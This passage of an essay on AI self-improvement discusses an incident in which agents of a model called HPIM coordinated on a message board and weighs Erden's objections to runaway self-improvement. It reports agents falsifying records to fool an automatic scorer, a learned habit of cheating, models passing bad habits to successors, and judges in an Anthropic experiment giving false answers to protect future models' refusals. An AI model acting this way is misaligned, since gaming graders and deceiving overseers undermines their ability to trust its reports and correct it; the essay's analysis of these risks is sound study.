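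The two August reports also seem to disagree about how reliable the records are, which matters for any future inquiry. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw to falsify records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the records OpenAI gave them. These were obvious tests aimed at the automatic scorer, not people, but better falsifications might have escaped notice. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already asked companies to log such incidents and let outsiders study which "motives" lay behind the worst of them and how training produced them.

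### From agents that do research to machines that improve themselves

The agents on the message board were also doing research, but nobody wanted the results. One agent acted as a director and sent hundreds of assignments, and agents passed parts of them on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the director. The group built shared tools and a way to prove who had written a message. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached, even with much more time.

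That has some bearing on an objection to the idea of self-improving AI. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, argues that present methods can't produce a machine that keeps developing, because a neural network destroys what it knew when it learns something new. Suppose a household robot learns to cook in one kitchen, and then its owner trains it in a second. The new training changes its parameters to suit the second kitchen, and nothing in the procedure protects its skill in the first. Engineers can mix old examples into the new training, but Erden thinks this becomes impractical as they accumulate.

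He overstates the effect when he calls these systems completely incapable of keeping old knowledge. Brown and Young's maze agents kept some of their first preferences through a second stage of training, and language models can still write English after being trained to write code. But he is right that a model doesn't normally learn anything lasting while it works. HPIM's parameters didn't change between 8 and 13 July, however much its agents discovered.

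The message board got round this limit by storing knowledge outside the model. An agent that joined on the third day could read what hundreds of others had found and start from there. Erden says that a language model's temporary learning from its prompt isn't really learning, because it leaves no permanent change. But once models can write notes for their successors to read, the group can retain what individual models learn.

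Notes can pass on facts and tools, but making an agent more intelligent requires changing the model, and the agents on the board never became any cleverer. The notes also spread mistakes. One agent predicted, from very little evidence, when the next wave of computer resets would come and warned others to prepare, but no wave came. The belief in the nonexistent check spread to agents that had never examined the evidence for it, and the group based most of its work on that belief.

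Forgetting is also less of an obstacle to the intelligence explosion that Good and Chalmers described, in which a machine designs its successor, because the successor can learn everything afresh from all the data together. Erden accepts that networks do this well. His second objection is more relevant. He says nobody can understand the inside of a large network well enough to take out one part and improve it, as an engineer would with an engine. Omohundro had assumed that a machine would study its own workings before changing them, and a machine that can't understand itself would lack that safeguard.

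An AI could still improve itself by trial and error, as developers improve models now. They train a new model, test it, and keep it if the results are good. HPIM shows how this can go wrong. OpenAI got the persistence and teamwork it was training for, but also a habit of cheating that it discovered much later. Erden's objection is therefore a better reason to expect careless self-improvement than to expect none. Erden himself thinks that a new kind of AI, modelled on the way organisms develop, would make a Singularity "a grounded prospect".

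How fast any of this could go still depends on the quantities in the T/(1 − q) formula, and we can't get a value for q from the incident. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, and their calculation remains a better guide than any single episode. But the episode does give us a reason to doubt that more labour brings proportionately more progress. Hundreds of agents worked for days, and much of their effort went into a problem that didn't exist. The results were much more useful in the investigation that followed, where people chose the questions and rejected many of the answers.

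People could hand over this work of choosing and checking as well, and the competition that Vinge described gives companies a reason to. A model's bad habits could then pass to its successors along with its skills. HPIM seems to have learned to use improvised message boards from runs in which earlier agents had already left notes on such boards and training rewarded the agents that used them. No agent planned to influence the next model. The labelling experiment at Anthropic, in which judges gave false answers to protect future models' refusals, suggests that some models might deliberately influence their successors if they had the chance.

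OpenAI could tell which models derived from HPIM, and it stopped those as well. Identifying affected models is harder if one model influences another indirectly, for example by writing some of the other's training text. Wijk and colleagues raise that possibility for HPIM in a footnote, but investigating it was outside the scope of their agreement with OpenAI.
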